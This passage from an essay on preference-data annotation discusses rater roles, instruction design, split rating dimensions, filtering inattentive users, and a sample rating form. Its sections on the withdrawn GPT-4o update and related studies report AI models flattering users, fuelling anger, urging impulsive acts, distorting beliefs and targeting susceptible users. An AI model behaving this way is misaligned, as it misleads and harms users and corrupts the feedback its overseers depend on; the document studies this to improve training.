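In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, so the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. In the evidence role, raters provide information the designers lack, such as whether a claim is true or what the raters' community believes or finds offensive. A surprising label therefore gives the designers a reason to change their minds. In the authority role, raters represent the public, somewhat like a small legislature, so the designers have a reason to follow the decision even if they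 still think it is mistaken.

The table applies Coyne's recommendations to a case in which 70 raters choose one answer and 30 the other.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of raters | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
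| Instructions | Ask what fits company policy | Ask what is true, given what the rater knows | Ask what most people would think | Ask what the system should be allowed to do |
| Validation | Compare with the designers' own answers or with other raters | Compare raters with one another | Don't treat disagreement as error | Don't treat disagreement as error |
| A 70–30 split | Usually record the majority's choice | Usually record the majority's choice | Record that 70% chose it | Decide what would be fair, perhaps starting from majority rule |

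OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mostly fits the extension role. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they favoured contractors who agreed with them. Anthropic's crowdworkers had more freedom to interpret "helpful", and the company didn't filter them by agreement, so Coyne places that project in the evidence role. His main example of the authority role is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets a developer choose which groups determine the verdict and in what proportions.

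A rater in any of these roles can usually give any of the four kinds of label. When she judges how well a response serves the van driver, for example, she can judge as OpenAI would, use her own knowledge of transport, or decide as a citizen what chatbots ought to do for people in his position. The exception is a label that records her own preference, which can't fit the extension role unless her preferences happen to match the designers'.

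Coyne thinks the right role depends on the question. Whether vans are exempt is a factual question, so it needs evidence from people who can find out. Whether a phrase is offensive depends largely on what a community thinks. A company can reasonably decide its chatbot's tone, since its own reputation is at stake. Whether the chatbot should argue for or against a driving charge is a political question, so he would give the public a say. Very few labelling projects could currently claim that kind of authority, because it requires a representative group and a company willing to be bound by the group's decisions. Coyne acknowledges that companies seldom explicitly agree to this.

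### Mixed instructions and separate questions

Raters can't take on one of these roles consistently if nobody tells them which one. OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions told contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a contractor who reads this can't tell whether to apply company policy, her own idea of harm or her community's standards. He calls the resulting mixture of judgements fragmentation, and suggests it may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

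The example is a little unfair to OpenAI. Its contractors also had detailed definitions, and researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room, so they probably understood fairly well that they should judge as OpenAI would. Coyne infers the confusion from the wording and calls for interviews with raters, but has none to confirm it. His criticism is more convincing when applied to instructions that only ask for the better answer.

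A company can also misdescribe its raters' role. It might present its labels as the verdict of experts or the public while dropping raters who disagree with its staff. The raters then seem partly responsible for a harmful answer, although the company kept control of the result.

Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. For the driving charge, people with the council's rules in front of them could judge the claim about vans, a sample of the public could decide whether the chatbot should take sides, and the company could judge tone. He cites earlier research in which training worked better with annotations of separate aspects than with overall ones.

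Splitting the label doesn't settle how much each part should count. Recall response C, which is thorough but contains an invented figure, and response D, which is accurate but thin. Suppose that C scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for accuracy, while D scores 0.5 and 0.95. If accuracy has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, the totals are

C = 0.9 − 0.3w and D = 0.5 + 0.45w

C wins if w is below about 0.53, and D wins if it is higher. If the developer instead requires an accuracy score of at least 0.9, D wins however helpful C is. Coyne admits that he has no answer to the weighting problem, but he correctly replies that a single overall label already contains a weighting, since a rater who picks C applies one without stating it. Separate scores at least let the developer see the weighting and change it.

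The proposal also takes more annotation time. If each judgement takes three minutes, collecting one overall judgement for each of 10,000 pairs takes 500 hours. Collecting four judgements per pair, each from a separate group, would take 2,000 hours. A developer could instead collect the overall judgement for every pair and the other three for only 1,000 pairs, which would take 650 hours. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar argument about checks on annotators' consistency. They think even a small set of checks would be informative, but don't specify how small it could be.

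Giving all the questions to one rater is cheaper, but she may not be able to judge each one separately. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were more likely to mark an answer as factually wrong when its only fault was being off topic, and people in the donation experiment rated the more persuasive AI higher on every question about its approach. A rater's answers to four questions might therefore all reflect the same general impression.

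Raters can sometimes keep two questions about an answer separate. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, the majority often chose one answer as more human and preferred the other. But raters probably find it easier to separate looking human from being likeable than to separate accuracy from helpfulness. A developer can test whether raters keep questions separate by taking a good answer about the charge and making one figure wrong. Among raters who check the figure, ratings of accuracy should fall and ratings of tone should stay the same. If both fall equally, asking those raters for separate ratings adds little, and the developer needs different people to rate each quality.

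Some raters will have no opinion on one of the questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point to survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. If a form doesn't offer that option, a developer may train on scores from people who had no opinion.

### Letting users rate their own answers

Users can also provide labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers to their own request and asks which they prefer. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) argue that users are the best judges of these answers because they know the subject better than hired annotators, who may be given requests on unfamiliar topics.

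The van driver also knows things that no expert could infer from his message, such as how often he drives into the centre, whether he wanted a quick yes or no, and whether he could follow the explanation. A hired rater has to guess all of this, and the studies of perspective taking give little reason to think that telling her to imagine being him would help.

Users have no duty to read carefully, however. Some may click on either answer to get back to what they were doing. Cai and Li propose a way to identify them that requires no inspection of the answers. The two answers come from different models, one of which attentive people are known to prefer more often. The chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is then

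P = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the chance that a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons and a random clicker in about 25, give or take three or four. With enough comparisons, the method can tell the two kinds of user apart fairly easily. When the models are equally good, μ is 0.5 and the method can't distinguish attentive users from random clickers.

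In four sets of simulations, Cai and Li removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive. This raised the trained model's win rate against its original version by 1 to 6 percentage points. But a reward model simulated the users, so the experiments included no people who could be flattered.

An attentive user can also judge badly. Suppose a user reads every word and always chooses the answer that flatters him. The filter will keep him as attentive if the stronger model flatters people more, and drop him as careless if the weaker model does. It will also drop any careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers.

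#### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company completed the release on 25 April, had recognised the problem by 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

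The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the changes, so its account doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

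OpenAI's tests before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings, choices between answers and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. If training has taught a model to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will also raise its score on a test of whether people approve.

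OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same update, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help if users eventually find out that an answer was wrong, but it won't help with users who never find out. The van driver might give a thumbs-up to a false claim that he is exempt, then change his mind when the first fine arrives.

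*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found signs of both kinds of user in more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. These had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The same was true of the rare conversations in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the AI. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted or made a value judgement under the AI's influence, and these conversations often included signs of regret.

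This is some of the most direct evidence that real users can approve of an answer because they don't know it has misled them, but it is still a correlation. The ratings covered whole conversations, the classifier made mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

The same study suggests that not every reward model shares users' apparent preference for problematic replies. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit such replies, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They then generated 32 replies to each and scored them with a reward model trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting the highest-scoring replies neither raised nor lowered the rate of problematic ones by much, so the reward model also offered little protection against them.

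Preference training may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy, for nine comparisons in all. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model's largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that used rewards a program could check.

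These results don't rule out users' ratings as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Yang and colleagues studied models trained on published datasets, not on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live chatbot, and some of the examples used in earlier training stages came from models that had already been through preference training. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also describes earlier research in which preference datasets rewarded answers that protected a user's self-image. The labels can therefore favour flattery even if training on them doesn't always make the finished model more sycophantic.

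An average over all users, such as the overall share of thumbs-up ratings, can hide harm to a few of them. According to *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), Williams and colleagues found in 2025 that training on user feedback can teach a model to target the most susceptible users when the model has access to their traits.

Users know whether an answer dealt with their request in a way they could use, so it makes sense to ask them about that. Somebody else should check the claims, unless the user has a source and a reason to consult it. The driver, for example, could rate how well each answer fitted his question while a hired rater looked up the exemption.

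### An annotation form for one pair of answers

When no user is available, a hired rater can record these judgements separately on a form. Suppose the driver asks only, "Do I have to pay the new charge for my van?" Answer A says confidently that vans like his are exempt. Answer B says that the rules vary and tells him how to ask the council.

The form's first instruction is for the rater to judge on behalf of the person who wrote the request, using her own knowledge and any sources she can find. This gives her a third-person stance and, in Coyne's terms, the role of providing evidence. Before seeing the answers, she estimates how likely it is that vans like the driver's are exempt. Someone therefore has to choose the important claim in advance and word the question neutrally. She gives a second estimate after reading the answers but before looking anything up, so that the effect of answer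 A can be separated from the effect of her search.

Here are the forms of two raters, Ana and Ben. Each question would also have a "can't tell" option.

| Field | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that vans like his are exempt, before reading | 50% | 20% |
| The same chance, after reading | 80% | 25% |
| Fit to the request if the claims are true, from 1 to 5 | A: 5, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 4 |
| Did you check the claim, and what did you find? | No | Yes, the council's website confirms it |
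| Which answer is better for this user? | A | A |

A dataset that keeps only the last row would record the same label for Ana and Ben. With the gains and losses used earlier, a rater should choose A only if her credence is above 75%. At 50%, Ana would have chosen B before reading the answers, so reading them seems to have decided her label. Ben would still have chosen B after reading, and the council's website changed his choice. The fields also show that Ana thought B hardly answered the question, while Ben thought both answers dealt with it equally well.

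A developer could give Ben's label more weight, or send Ana's label to someone with time to check the claim. The form has no control group, so the change in Ana's credence isn't a proper estimate of how persuasive answer A is.

Ben's search also shows whether reading the answers left Ana better informed. The exemption is real, so the squared error of her credence fell from (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 to (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the council's website had said that vans must pay, her error would have risen from 0.25 to 0.64, and her form would have been the same.
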